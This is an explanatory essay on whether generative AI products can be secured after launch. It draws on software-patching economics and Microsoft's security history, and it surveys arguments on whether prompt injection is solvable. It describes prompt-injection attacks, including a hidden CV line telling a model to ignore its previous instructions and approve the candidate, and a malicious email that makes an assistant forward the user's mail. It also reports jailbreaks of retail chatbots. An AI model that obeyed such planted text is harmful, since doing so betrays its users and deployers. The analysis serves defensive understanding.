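# Safety and security of generative AI products after launch

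## What a generative AI product is, and the claim about adding security later

A generative AI product is a product or service that gives users text, images, speech or code that a model has newly produced. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known examples, but the term also covers assistants on shop websites and machine-written summaries above search results. Such a product usually involves a provider, which trains or supplies the model, and a deployer, which offers the model to users in its own product. Sometimes one company does both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

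Software firms have often released a product first and secured it later. Websites are a standard example. In a SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a field on a web page, and the site's database runs them. The attack dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. By the peak, many websites depended on databases, but few had defences. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and leaks, and the flaw is now rare. Practitioners disagree about whether releasing first and securing later suits a product that writes its own answers.

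### How the parts fit together

Suppose a furniture shop adds a chat assistant to its website to help customers choose products, track orders and return goods. A customer asks whether a tall oak wardrobe has to be fixed to the wall.

The question arrives through the user interface, here a chat window. The shop's own software then searches the catalogue and the assembly manuals for passages about that wardrobe. Engineers call this step retrieval-augmented generation. Without it, the model could draw only on its training data, which stops at some date and probably contains nothing about the shop's stock. Next, the software combines the retrieved passages, the conversation so far and the new question into one text, with the system prompt at the top. The system prompt is the deployer's standing instructions to the model, for instance to discuss only furniture and to send complaints to a human.

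The joined text goes to the model. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes a model as a set of numerical weights arranged in layers. The provider first adjusts the weights on an enormous body of text, so that the model predicts the next word. The provider then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a much smaller set of examples so that it holds a conversation and declines certain requests. If the shop has connected tools to the model, such as an order lookup, the model can output a structured request instead of a reply. The surrounding software runs the lookup and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer.

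Guardrails are checks outside the model that block or change its inputs or outputs. One guardrail might block a question before it reaches the model, while another might replace an unacceptable draft reply with a refusal. Many guardrails are themselves AI models, called classifiers, trained to sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. The Stanford lecture *AI Safety Part I* (Stamos, 2026) lists classifiers among the usual defences of a running service, along with limits on how many requests a user can send.

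This assembly is harder to predict than ordinary software. Rescorla explains that programmers write ordinary software as rules and, although they make mistakes, the result behaves much as they expect in normal use. Nobody can reliably predict what a trained model will do with a new input, even one very close to its training examples. The same question asked twice can also get two different answers, so a correct reply about the wardrobe on Monday is some evidence that Tuesday's reply will be correct, but doesn't guarantee it.

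### Who can change what after launch

| Part | What the provider can change | What the deployer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, the version behind a given name, the retirement date | The choice of model; the weights only if it runs an open model or has access to fine-tuning |
| System prompt | The prompt in the provider's own apps | The whole prompt in its own product |
| Retrieved documents and tools | Those the provider hosts | Which documents the software searches, which tools it connects and what they may do |
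| Guardrails | Filters on the hosted service | Filters in its own software |
| User interface | The provider's own apps | Warnings, the route to human staff, the off switch |

A business that rents a hosted model can therefore change almost everything around the model within hours, but very little in the model itself. It also cannot keep the same model indefinitely, because the provider can retire it. OpenAI gives customers at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, but it may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice. It reserves the right to move faster where safety or compliance requires. The deployer has to test the replacement, and OpenAI advises running representative requests through both models and comparing the results before switching.

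Providers sometimes change the model behind a fixed name. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 24 June 2026 the company updated "chat-latest", a name that always points to the current fast model in ChatGPT. A deployer that had built on that name got a different model without changing its own code. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change*, written for ChatGPT users, acknowledges that even subtle changes in how a model responds may affect people's workflows.

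Control over the other parts is moving to the deployer, at least at OpenAI. The company set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for the reusable prompts it stored for customers, and told them to move the text into their own application code. From January 2027, its remaining self-serve customers can no longer start new fine-tuning jobs, which removes one of the few ways a deployer could alter the model.

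Providers also change their safety measures after launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions when it released new versions of its strongest models in September 2026. The programmer Simon Willison noticed a new paragraph on illegal substances in the system prompt for one of them, Claude Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the prompt in the company's own apps do not apply to the programming interface through which other firms use the model, so the furniture shop would have to write its own rule about illegal substances if it wanted one.

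The parts of a product also depend on one another, so a prompt tuned to one model may suit the next one badly. The Decoder reported that Anthropic cut 80 percent of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, after moving to a new class of models, because long instructions and examples had begun to hold the models back.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so deployers can retrain it as they like. Stamos points out that a provider can fix a hosted model centrally and at once, but cannot reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

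### Output failures, vulnerabilities and outages

An output failure is any off-topic, unsafe or materially false answer that reaches a user. An answer that a guardrail catches first does not count as an output failure.

Off-topic output is an answer outside the task the deployer offers the product for, whether or not it does harm. In March 2026, a user got the customer service assistant of Chipotle, a restaurant chain, to answer coding questions. Chipotle then fixed the problem. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) found "no real consumer outrage", mostly jokes, though the chain had risked paying for a lot of computation unrelated to selling food.

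Unsafe output can harm the user or other people. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories on the social network X. Gold reported for CNN, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, that the company apologised and blamed a system update that had made Grok draw on existing user posts, including extremist ones. The update was active for 16 hours. By xAI's account, an ordinary software change after launch caused the unsafe output. The definition classifies failures by what reaches the user, whatever the cause.

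Materially false output contains an error that matters to someone who relies on it or to someone it describes. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) discusses a German case in which Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. A regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google on 28 May 2026. A shop is more likely to face a smaller error, such as a made-up returns period. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes this kind of error, in which chatbots fill gaps with invented answers that sound like company policy.

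These kinds can overlap. AutoRabit, a company that sells tools for software developers, had a chatbot on its website. When reporters from The Information, a technology news site, asked the chatbot about psilocybin mushrooms, it gave an answer that was both off-topic and unsafe, recommending that first-time users take a smaller dose.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do what its owner forbids. It is a property of the system and can go unused for years, whereas an output failure is an event that has already happened to a user. Rescorla makes the usual distinction between safety, which concerns misbehaviour when nobody is malicious, and security, which concerns misbehaviour that an attacker provokes. He adds that the distinction blurs. Models sometimes refuse innocent requests, so honest users learn to rephrase them and keep trying, and their messages start to look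 like attacks.

The characteristic vulnerability of generative products is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows text in a message or document as an instruction. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score candidates' CVs. One candidate, with no direct access to the system, hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The model may comply, because nothing inside it firmly separates instructions from the material it is meant to read. Prompt injection can also work without producing an answer that looks wrong. In one of Rescorla's examples, an assistant summarises a malicious email, which causes it to send the user's mail to someone else.

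Jailbreaking is the related practice in which users themselves word a request to get past the limits that the provider or deployer has set.

During an outage, users know that they have no answer. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *Elevated errors in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a partial outage that affected conversations and voice mode. According to APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage* (2026), the trouble began at 20:45 UTC, and by 21:11 OpenAI had applied a mitigation and error rates had fallen. Someone who reads a false returns policy usually has no sign that anything is wrong, and the shop's servers show no errors.

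Organisations need different tools to monitor their deployed systems for each of these faults. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) therefore use separate categories for whether a system works as intended, whether its service runs reliably and whether it resists attack. They acknowledge that the categories overlap.

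An incident at the clothing retailer Gap, which Chai's *The Gap incident* dates to December 2025, is hard to classify. Gap's shopping assistant answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, the startup whose software ran the assistant, said that a "bad actor" had been trying to jailbreak more than a dozen of its clients' assistants. According to Sierra, its abuse detection stopped every attempt except the one at Gap, where someone had "inadvertently misconfigured" the guardrails. EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns* adds that Sierra has since corrected the settings. The answers themselves were off-topic output. On Sierra's account, the incident also involved a vulnerability, because the misconfiguration let an outsider do what Gap had forbidden. Sierra had an interest in stressing the attacker, but both descriptions can be true, and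 a count of either kind of incident should include this one.

Sierra's correction was a patch, a change sent to a released product to remove a particular flaw. The word works well for correcting a wrong setting, but less well when a deployer adds a sentence to a system prompt, because the sentence may only make the unwanted answer less common.

### The claim that safety and security cannot wait

The case against securing generative products later runs as follows:

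1. Earlier software was usable while insecure, because its security was separate from its function.
2. Its flaws could be patched cheaply after release.
3. In a generative product the output is the product, so an output failure does damage from the first day.
4. Therefore safety and security cannot wait until after launch.

Versions of the conclusion are common. Venture in Security's *We have already failed to secure AI* argues that if the industry cannot secure AI infrastructure today, it will not manage to later. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, holds that AI is software like any other and that shortcuts in it are particularly dangerous. David C fears that applications built without prompt injection in mind will bring a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused. All three are writing about attackers, while the third premise also covers customers who mean no harm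 and get a bad answer.

The argument's second premise concerns only earlier software. The conclusion also depends on a missing claim, that nobody can repair a generative product as cheaply or as quickly as earlier software. Otherwise, a deployer could accept some damage on the first day and fix the fault the next, more or less as Chipotle did.

"Cannot wait" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a product should have some protection when it launches or, more strongly, that protection added afterwards cannot be adequate. Grossman (2026), in *AI Security will be Bolted On*, written for a security vendor's blog, argues against the stronger reading. Researchers discovered SQL injection, buffer overflows and hundreds of other techniques only after the underlying technology was in use, often very widely, so no amount of discipline at the design stage would have stopped them. He expects the same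 of AI and concludes that some of its security will always be added late. His argument is persuasive for novel attacks but much weaker for off-topic answers, because anyone can foresee before launch that customers will ask a furniture assistant for homework help.

Each premise needs different evidence. The history of software bears on the first, and SQL injection supports it with a qualification. A website with the flaw could still sell sofas correctly, but the years of leaks did harm. Economic models of when firms choose to fix flaws, and measurements of what late fixes cost, bear on the second.

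Case reports, counts of incidents and losses, and court rulings test the third premise. The Munich ruling comes close to stating it in legal terms. The court reasoned that an overview contains assertions that appear in none of the pages it cites, so Google must answer for them as its own content. It also refused to make users responsible for checking them. The decision is interim, and Google is set to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). Chipotle's experience is evidence against the premise. CX Foundation's rule of thumb is that such a lapse seriously affects trust only when it involves prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. The premise looks sound for some outputs and weak for others, and how many fall into each group is an empirical question.

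The most direct evidence about adding security later would come from controlled experiments that add protection to a finished model and measure what the protection fails to stop. Studies of monitoring also matter because a deployer can fix only the failures it notices.

If the furniture shop's assistant holds 100,000 conversations a month and has no safeguards, and 1% of those conversations contain at least one output failure, that makes 1,000 failed conversations a month, or about 33 a day. Both the volume and the failure rate are invented. At that rate, a shop that launched without guardrails and took three months to add them would have had 3,000 failed conversations by then. The total does not measure how much harm was done. If 990 of a month's failures are answers to homework questions and ten are wrong advice about fixing wardrobes to walls, nearly all of the danger comes from the ten.

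## How earlier software was fixed after release: economic models and measured costs

Whether a software firm fixes a flaw before or after launch depends a good deal on who pays for the harm in between. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson made this argument in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), beginning with fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

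Anderson's general rule is that problems follow when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. PC software vendors and computer owners were often able to prevent failures that harmed someone else. The economist Hal Varian, whom Anderson cites, pointed out that people might spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect their own machine but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers using it against Amazon.

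Vendors also gained by entering a market quickly, because software markets tend to end up with one dominant firm. A program is worth more to each user when many other people use it, the first copy costs a great deal to produce and later copies almost nothing, and customers who have invested in one system find it expensive to leave. Anderson described the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and called it perfectly rational in many such markets.

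Security could even make a platform less attractive to developers. Windows needed independent developers to write programs for it, and mandatory access controls would have made their work harder. Anderson gives this as the reason Windows 95 and 98 shipped with little or no security support. Buyers did not correct the problem, because most could not tell a secure product from an insecure one. A careful vendor therefore had trouble charging more for a secure product, much as the owner of a sound used car cannot get its full value from buyers who fear a bad one.

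The evidence for these arguments consists of cases. The comparison of banks comes closest to a test, but it covers only four countries, whose banks probably differed in other ways too. Still, Anderson shows convincingly that shipping insecure software could be a rational choice for a firm.

### The "sell first, fix later" model

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) formally models a vendor's choice of when to release a product and how much to invest in repairing it afterwards. Longer testing reduces the number of bugs in the released product but delays sales.

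The model depends on the fact that a patch is developed once and then costs almost nothing to send to each additional customer. A patch that costs $500,000 to develop works out at $50 per customer for 10,000 customers, but only 50 cents per customer for a million. The profit from selling early, however, grows with the number of customers, so a large market favours releasing a buggier product early and patching it later.

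A simplified version, with fewer moving parts than the published model, makes the reasoning easier to check. Suppose a product has *N* customers. Launching early earns the vendor an extra profit *g* per customer, the bugs cost the vendor *h* per customer until it repairs them, and the patch costs *F* to develop. Launching early pays if

*N* × (*g* − *h*) > *F*.

If *g* is larger than *h*, some market is big enough to make early launch worthwhile. Now take a manufacturer of kettles, which has to repair each faulty kettle separately at a cost *r*. Launching early pays if

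*N* × (*g* − *h* − *r*) > 0.

Here *N* makes no difference to the decision, because an early launch that loses money on each kettle loses money however many are sold. In Arora and colleagues' model, market size likewise affects the quality of software but not of physical goods. For comparable costs, a software monopolist in the model releases a product with more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods, and then invests more in support after the sale.

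They also find, more surprisingly, that a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because a monopolist keeps its price high and so sells to fewer people than could benefit, and a smaller market makes early release less attractive. Customers would be better off getting a buggier program sooner, provided that the vendor then repaired it.

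Competition strengthens the incentive to release software early. In an earlier working paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) extended the model to two competing firms and found that the firm whose product offers customers more value always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its first release has more bugs, but customers can use the product sooner and get better support afterwards. The paper also found that investment in patching and early entry reinforce each other, since a firm that is good at repairs can launch sooner.

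These results do not justify insecure software in general. Anderson's examples include harm to people who are not customers, such as the targets of attacks from badly protected machines, and a vendor has little reason to count that harm. The reasoning also depends on a patch removing the defect it is meant to fix, which may not happen with defects in generated output.

### A worked example

Suppose a vendor knows of 50 defects in a finished product (all figures here are invented). Fixing them before launch would delay the product by three months and cost the vendor $3 million. Patching them after launch would cost $0.5 million, plus the vendor's share of any harm the defects cause in the meantime.

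If the vendor bears $20,000 of harm for each of the 50 defects, the harm comes to $1 million. Patches add $500,000, so shipping now costs $1.5 million, half the cost of waiting, and the vendor ships. At $60,000 per defect, shipping now costs $3.5 million and the vendor waits. The break-even point is $50,000 per defect, where $2.5 million of harm plus the patches equals the $3 million cost of waiting.

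Anderson's argument concerns the share of the harm that the vendor bears. If each defect does $200,000 of harm but customers absorb nine-tenths of it, the vendor bears only $20,000 per defect and ships. The total harm is $10 million, of which $9 million falls on customers. The vendor would wait if it had to bear more than a quarter of the harm.

Market size can also change the decision. When each defect causes $52,000 of harm, shipping immediately costs $3.1 million and waiting costs $3 million, so the vendor narrowly prefers to wait. If the number of customers doubles, the harm and the loss from delay double too. Waiting then costs $6 million. Shipping immediately costs $5.7 million, because the harm rises to $5.2 million but the patches still cost only $0.5 million. The vendor therefore ships immediately, and customers get the defects even though the harm and the loss from delay are the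 same for each of them as before.

### Hosted software and reports from users

In the example, a vendor that bears more of the harm is more likely to wait. Vendors of software as a service, which run the software themselves and rent access to it, bear a larger share of the costs of defects than vendors whose customers install the program on their own computers. One might therefore expect them to be more cautious.

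Choudhary and Zhang (2015), in *Patching the Cloud*, modelled this case and found the opposite. The hosted vendor does best by releasing earlier and with more defects than the traditional vendor, and by patching a smaller proportion of them. It still makes a larger profit. A plausible reason is that customers value a service more when someone else deals with its faults, so each month's delay loses the vendor more revenue. That would change the $3 million in the worked example as well as the harm per defect.

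Choudhary and Zhang add that the hosted vendor may leave fewer defects after patching than would be socially efficient, even though it leaves more than a traditional vendor does. So making the vendor pay for more of the damage does not necessarily delay the launch, and more defects are not necessarily worse for society. Both conclusions are theoretical, but they matter for generative AI because many deployers rent hosted models and offer their own products as online services.

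Releasing early can also help a vendor find the defects. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, built a model in which users' computers report errors to the vendor. If the product starts with *B* bugs and people have found *D* of them by time *t*, then new discoveries arrive at the rate

d*D*/d*t* = λ(*t*) × (*B* − *D*).

Discoveries slow down as fewer bugs remain. Before release, λ depends only on the vendor's testers. After release, it grows with the number of users who send reports.

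Suppose, with invented rates, that testers find each bug at a rate of 0.02 a week and a large group of users at 0.10. In a product with 1,000 bugs, the testers would find about 180 in ten weeks and the users about 630. The effect can be large in practice too. In a 2002 memo quoted by August and Niculescu, Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, wrote that error reporting had let the company address 29 percent of the errors involving Windows XP and the applications running on it by the first service pack.

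Users who run into bugs also think worse of the firm. In the model, this loss of goodwill grows with the number of remaining bugs multiplied by the number of users, so a bug loses the firm less goodwill when it turns up early, while few people have the product. August and Niculescu found that a higher rate of reporting can make it better to delay release. Automatic crash reports also have a limit for security, because a vulnerability that nobody has attacked usually produces no report.

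### Whether late fixes cost more

Many software engineers would object that the worked example greatly understates the cost of late repair, because they believe a defect becomes much harder to fix the longer it stays in a system. The engineer Barry Boehm reported this effect in 1976, and his 1981 book included a widely copied curve in which the cost of a fix in large projects rises about a hundredfold before delivery. The idea is intuitive because one wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code.

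Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found little data behind the belief that issues cost more to fix the longer they are left. Nearly every citation they followed led back to Boehm's book or related work. One later paper listed nine sources for the rising cost, but only Boehm's book used real project data. The others included fictitious examples and a pen-and-paper exercise. Practitioners in a small survey still agreed more strongly with the claim that requirements errors cost most to fix in production than with any of the other ten "laws" of software engineering they were shown.

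Menzies and colleagues then tested the belief on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The teams had logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The researchers estimated the time per fix by dividing the time a review or test took by the number of defects it dealt with. The estimate includes the time spent finding the defect, repairing it and checking the repair.

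The median times, in minutes, hardly rose:

| When the defect arose | Fixed at the earliest check | Fixed in system testing |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 11 |
| Requirements | 13 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 13 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The only significant increase was for planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing, where developers test small parts of a program separately. Times for the slowest tenth of fixes did not grow explosively either. For requirements errors, the 90th percentile tripled from 42 minutes to 126.

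This is good evidence against a universal law, but it doesn't show what a patch costs after release, because the data end before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reasonably reply to Boehm's curve that the older studies reported steep increases well before delivery, so the effect should have appeared in their own sample if it were general.

The projects were also fairly small, with a median team of six people and a median length of about two months. They all used the Team Software Process, a method that emphasises early reviews and careful records, and teams that choose it may be unusually disciplined. The researchers did not account for the severity of defects.

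The gap is wider still for security flaws. The defect records had no separate category for vulnerabilities, and minutes of a developer's time leave out most of what a vulnerability costs. A missing input check might take ten minutes to add in either month, but after release an attacker may already have used the flaw to copy a database. The vendor also has to get the fix onto other people's machines.

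*An industrial study on the differences between pre-release and post-release bugs* examined 37 projects at the bank BGL BNP Paribas and found that bugs that reached production were more complex to fix than those found before release. Developers had to change several source files, often in different programming languages, as well as configuration files. About 82 percent of these bugs involved adding code, which suggests that the developers had left something out. The study does not show that delay made the bugs harder to fix. Testing probably catches the easy ones, so those it misses would have been harder to fix at any stage.

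Older figures for late fixes vary widely. At workshops that Menzies and colleagues describe, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that a defect in a large project cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, to fix after delivery as early on, but nobody can check the underlying data. Figures from NASA's Johnson Space Center put the time to fix certain non-critical defects at 1.2 hours early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it. The $0.5 million in the worked example is therefore a plausible cost for fixing some sets of 50 defects but much too low for others.

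### How vendors patch in practice

Real vendors respond to pressure, although the economic models let them choose their patching effort freely. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* combined records from CERT, which coordinates responses to vulnerabilities, with data from the security site SecurityFocus, and found that publishing a vulnerability makes vendors patch it faster. This fits Anderson's account well. While a flaw is secret, the vendor can ignore it with little consequence, but publication makes attacks easier and lets customers see who is responsible.

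Several vendors often share a security flaw, for example because their products contain the same code. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that the time a vendor took to patch such a flaw depended both on competitors that shared it and on firms in quite different markets that shared it. The second effect is probably due to disclosure, since the first patch released shows attackers where to look in the other products.

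A patch released quickly may also be faulty. Hurley (2022), in IT Brew, listed incomplete or faulty fixes from several large vendors. VMware released a patch in October 2021 that attackers could bypass, and five driver fixes that Dell issued in May 2021 still left Windows open to attacks on its core. Jerry Murphy, an analyst at the research firm Nemertes, told Hurley that vendors skip full testing because customers are suffering and need the fix at once.

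Customers must then install the patch. August, Dao and Kim describe system administrators who have to monitor and process a large number of patches, and ordinary users who find updates and restarts inconvenient. A substantial portion of users choose not to patch. August and colleagues suggest that vendors charge users for the right to decide whether to patch, and that cheaper copies update automatically. In 2017, the WannaCry malware disrupted several National Health Service trusts in the UK because a patch released two months earlier had not been installed. Hosting avoids this problem because the vendor updates its own servers.

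Even prompt and correct patches have trouble keeping up with attackers if each one removes a single flaw. Anderson illustrates this with a product that contains a million bugs, each of which shows up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, which is only 1 percent of the total, so the attacker's bug is probably still there. (Anderson's text gives the defender 100,000 bugs and a 10 percent chance, but those figures are ten times too high for the rates he assumes, and the correct ones strengthen his point.)

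Anderson names a few ways out of this trap. A single change, more extensive than a patch, might remove a whole group of bugs. For example, a new compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, can prevent one common type of memory error everywhere. Better defaults eventually made SQL injection rare in much the same way.

### Microsoft's change of course in 2002

Microsoft is a well-known example of a firm that could no longer rely on patching alone. In 2001, worms (programs that spread between computers on their own) repeatedly attacked Windows systems. One of them, Code Red, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software and infected more than 300,000 computers, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing*.

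On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing". He wrote that when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted this as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top. The Register mocked Gates for citing a change to Outlook as a success, since Microsoft had taken years to stop malicious attachments from launching automatically. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) argued that Microsoft would have to earn trust.

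The company acted on the memo. In the last week of January, about four people taught secure programming to the 8,500 people who contributed to Windows, in ten full sessions in a room for some 950. Steve Lipner, one of the programme's leaders, recalled in CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that everyone stopped other work from 1 February to work on security. They began with threat models, which set out how an attacker might get into a system, and then reviewed code and attacked their own software. The stoppage lasted through February and March. If all 8,500 people took part for the full two months, it took about 1,400 person-years.

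Lipner later told Infosecurity Magazine that it had been chaotic. He called the threat modelling methods "immature and pretty awful" and said the security team stayed only just ahead of the developers it was teaching. By autumn, though, they had found and fixed many bugs.

In 2004, Microsoft made this security work permanent as the Security Development Lifecycle. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how it adds security tasks to every phase of development. Designers draw up threat models, programmers run tools that scan the code for known kinds of mistakes, and the team later reviews the code and tests its security. The team can therefore find a problem in the design before anyone has written code that depends on it.

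Most of the evidence that this worked comes from Microsoft. *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) reports the company's statement that the process had "significantly reduced" both the number and the severity of vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* also cites tests by an outside researcher, Dan Kaminsky, who fed programs malformed data and found significantly fewer vulnerabilities than before. The improvement was probably real, but other things also changed in those years, including programming tools, and no comparable company kept its practices unchanged to serve as a control.

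### How far the two premises were true

The case against securing generative products later starts from the premise that earlier software was usable while insecure because its security was separate from its function. It is largely true that insecure software was usable, since people bought Windows 95 in great numbers and did useful work with it. But it is doubtful that security was separate from function, because insecurity was sometimes part of what made the software usable. Outlook's automatic launching of attachments was both convenient and dangerous, and Microsoft could remove the danger only by removing some of the convenience. Weak access controls also made work easier for developers.

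The premise also fits only part of the software industry. Anderson's later textbook chapter, *Secure Systems Development*, explains that safety engineers assume they are building safety in from the start. Makers of software for cars, aircraft and medical devices have to follow approved procedures and test in specified ways before they sell anything. However, certification can delay an urgent security patch.

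The second premise, that vendors could patch flaws cheaply after release, holds for an isolated flaw if one counts only the vendor's costs. Arora and colleagues use their model to explain why the cost per customer can become tiny, and the data on the 171 projects give no reason to assume that every delayed fix is ruinously expensive. The total cost is higher once it includes failed patches, administrators' time and the damage to people who never installed the update. It is much higher still when the same kind of mistake occurs throughout a product, as Microsoft found when it stopped work on Windows for two months.

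That stoppage is nevertheless evidence that security work can succeed after release. Windows was already the dominant operating system, and Microsoft improved it substantially without withdrawing it from sale. But the company still had to issue patches, and Howard told developers in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software* that they would never reach zero vulnerabilities.

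## Arguments over whether generated output can be secured after launch

Microsoft could repair Windows after release because its engineers could find faulty code and replace it. Several security researchers argue that a language model has no comparable part that engineers can find and replace, so repairs to a generative product after launch will always be weaker. Grossman replies that many attacks become known only after a technology is widely used, so some security work has to happen after launch.

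How much these arguments matter depends on the product. The furniture shop's assistant mostly answers questions, using a hosted model. Suppose the shop also runs an agent, a model that uses tools step by step to complete a task, and lets it issue refunds, while a toy maker has sold thousands of bears that talk with small children. A bad answer does different damage in each case, and the owner has different ways to correct it.

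### One stream of text

Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*, start from how a model reads. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model receives the deployer's instructions and everybody else's text as one sequence of tokens, the words and pieces of words that it processes.
2. Nothing in the sequence marks which tokens have the authority to give instructions.
3. A fix that worked against every attack would need such a mark.
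4. Therefore no fix to a finished model can reliably stop outside text from acting as an instruction.

Some researchers argue that the obvious defenses against prompt injection fail. A developer can put markers around outside text, but attackers can write the same markers. If the developer ranks instructions by importance, attackers can claim a high rank for their own. Attackers can also fool a second model that checks the first.

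SQL injection looks like the same problem, and programmers solved it. A vulnerable website builds a database command by joining its own words to whatever the visitor typed. A parameterised query keeps the two apart by sending the command with a gap in it and supplying the visitor's text separately, as a value to fill the gap. If a visitor to the furniture shop types a database command into the search box, the database looks for a product with that name and finds none. David C points out that this works whatever the input, so programmers don't have to foresee particular attacks. They could also make the change years after launch, one query at a time, without customers noticing.

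David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent, because they only predict the next token. He prefers to compare a model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with wide powers that can be tricked into using them for someone with fewer. Engineers can correct an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that developers can only reduce the risk and its consequences.

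Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set out to prove that the risk can never reach zero. They ask how well anyone could tell, from a model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible method errs with probability

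*P* = ½ × (1 − *TV*).

*TV*, the total variation distance, measures how much the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (no overlap). The word "help" starts out as the same list of numbers in the system prompt and in a customer's message, so *TV* is below 1 at that stage and some errors in telling trusted from untrusted text are unavoidable. The best possible method mislabels one item in 100 when *TV* is 0.98 and one in 10,000 when it is 0.9998.

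The theorem does not cover the deeper parts of the model, where a word's representation also reflects the words around it. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there. Their security property allows a decision such as a refusal to depend on what a message means, but not on how someone has encoded it. Many real attacks may not need to disguise their meaning through encoding. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective ones increasingly resemble social engineering, the trickery that con artists use on people. A plausible lie has a different meaning from an honest request, so a model could satisfy the property and still act on the lie.

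The second premise is also less permanent than it sounds, because researchers can add a mark for data to a trained model. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave each token a different representation when it appears as data. They took the numbers that represent the token in pairs and rotated each pair by a quarter turn, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). They then fine-tuned the model on about 52,000 ordinary examples, without repeating the expensive first stage of training. Attacks succeeded 4.9 percent of the time on one test and 28.1 percent on another, compared with 14.7 and 45.6 percent for models that had only markers and a prompt to separate data from instructions. The method needs software that can already identify which text is data, as an email program can.

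*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a newer attempt, which wraps every instruction and piece of data in a labelled block. It trains the model to carry out an instruction only when an explicit call names that instruction.

Both methods still rely on the model learning to respect the labels, whereas a database enforces the separation regardless of what anyone types. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the challenge as making such labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative".

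Schneier's position has shifted. Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier Reminds LLM Engineers About the Risks of Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities* quotes his earlier prediction that some researcher would one day separate the data from the instructions. In the essay on the OODA loop, he and Raghavan wrote that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs". In their later essay, *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, they call the problem unsolvable in one passage but admit in another that they don't know whether anyone can build an immune model. The more cautious statement fits the evidence better. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

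The argument therefore succeeds against the claim that adjusting a current model can stop prompt injection, but it doesn't show that the whole product can't be fixed. Pant and colleagues exclude from their theorem any system in which software outside the model decides whether a tool may run.

### No faulty line to correct

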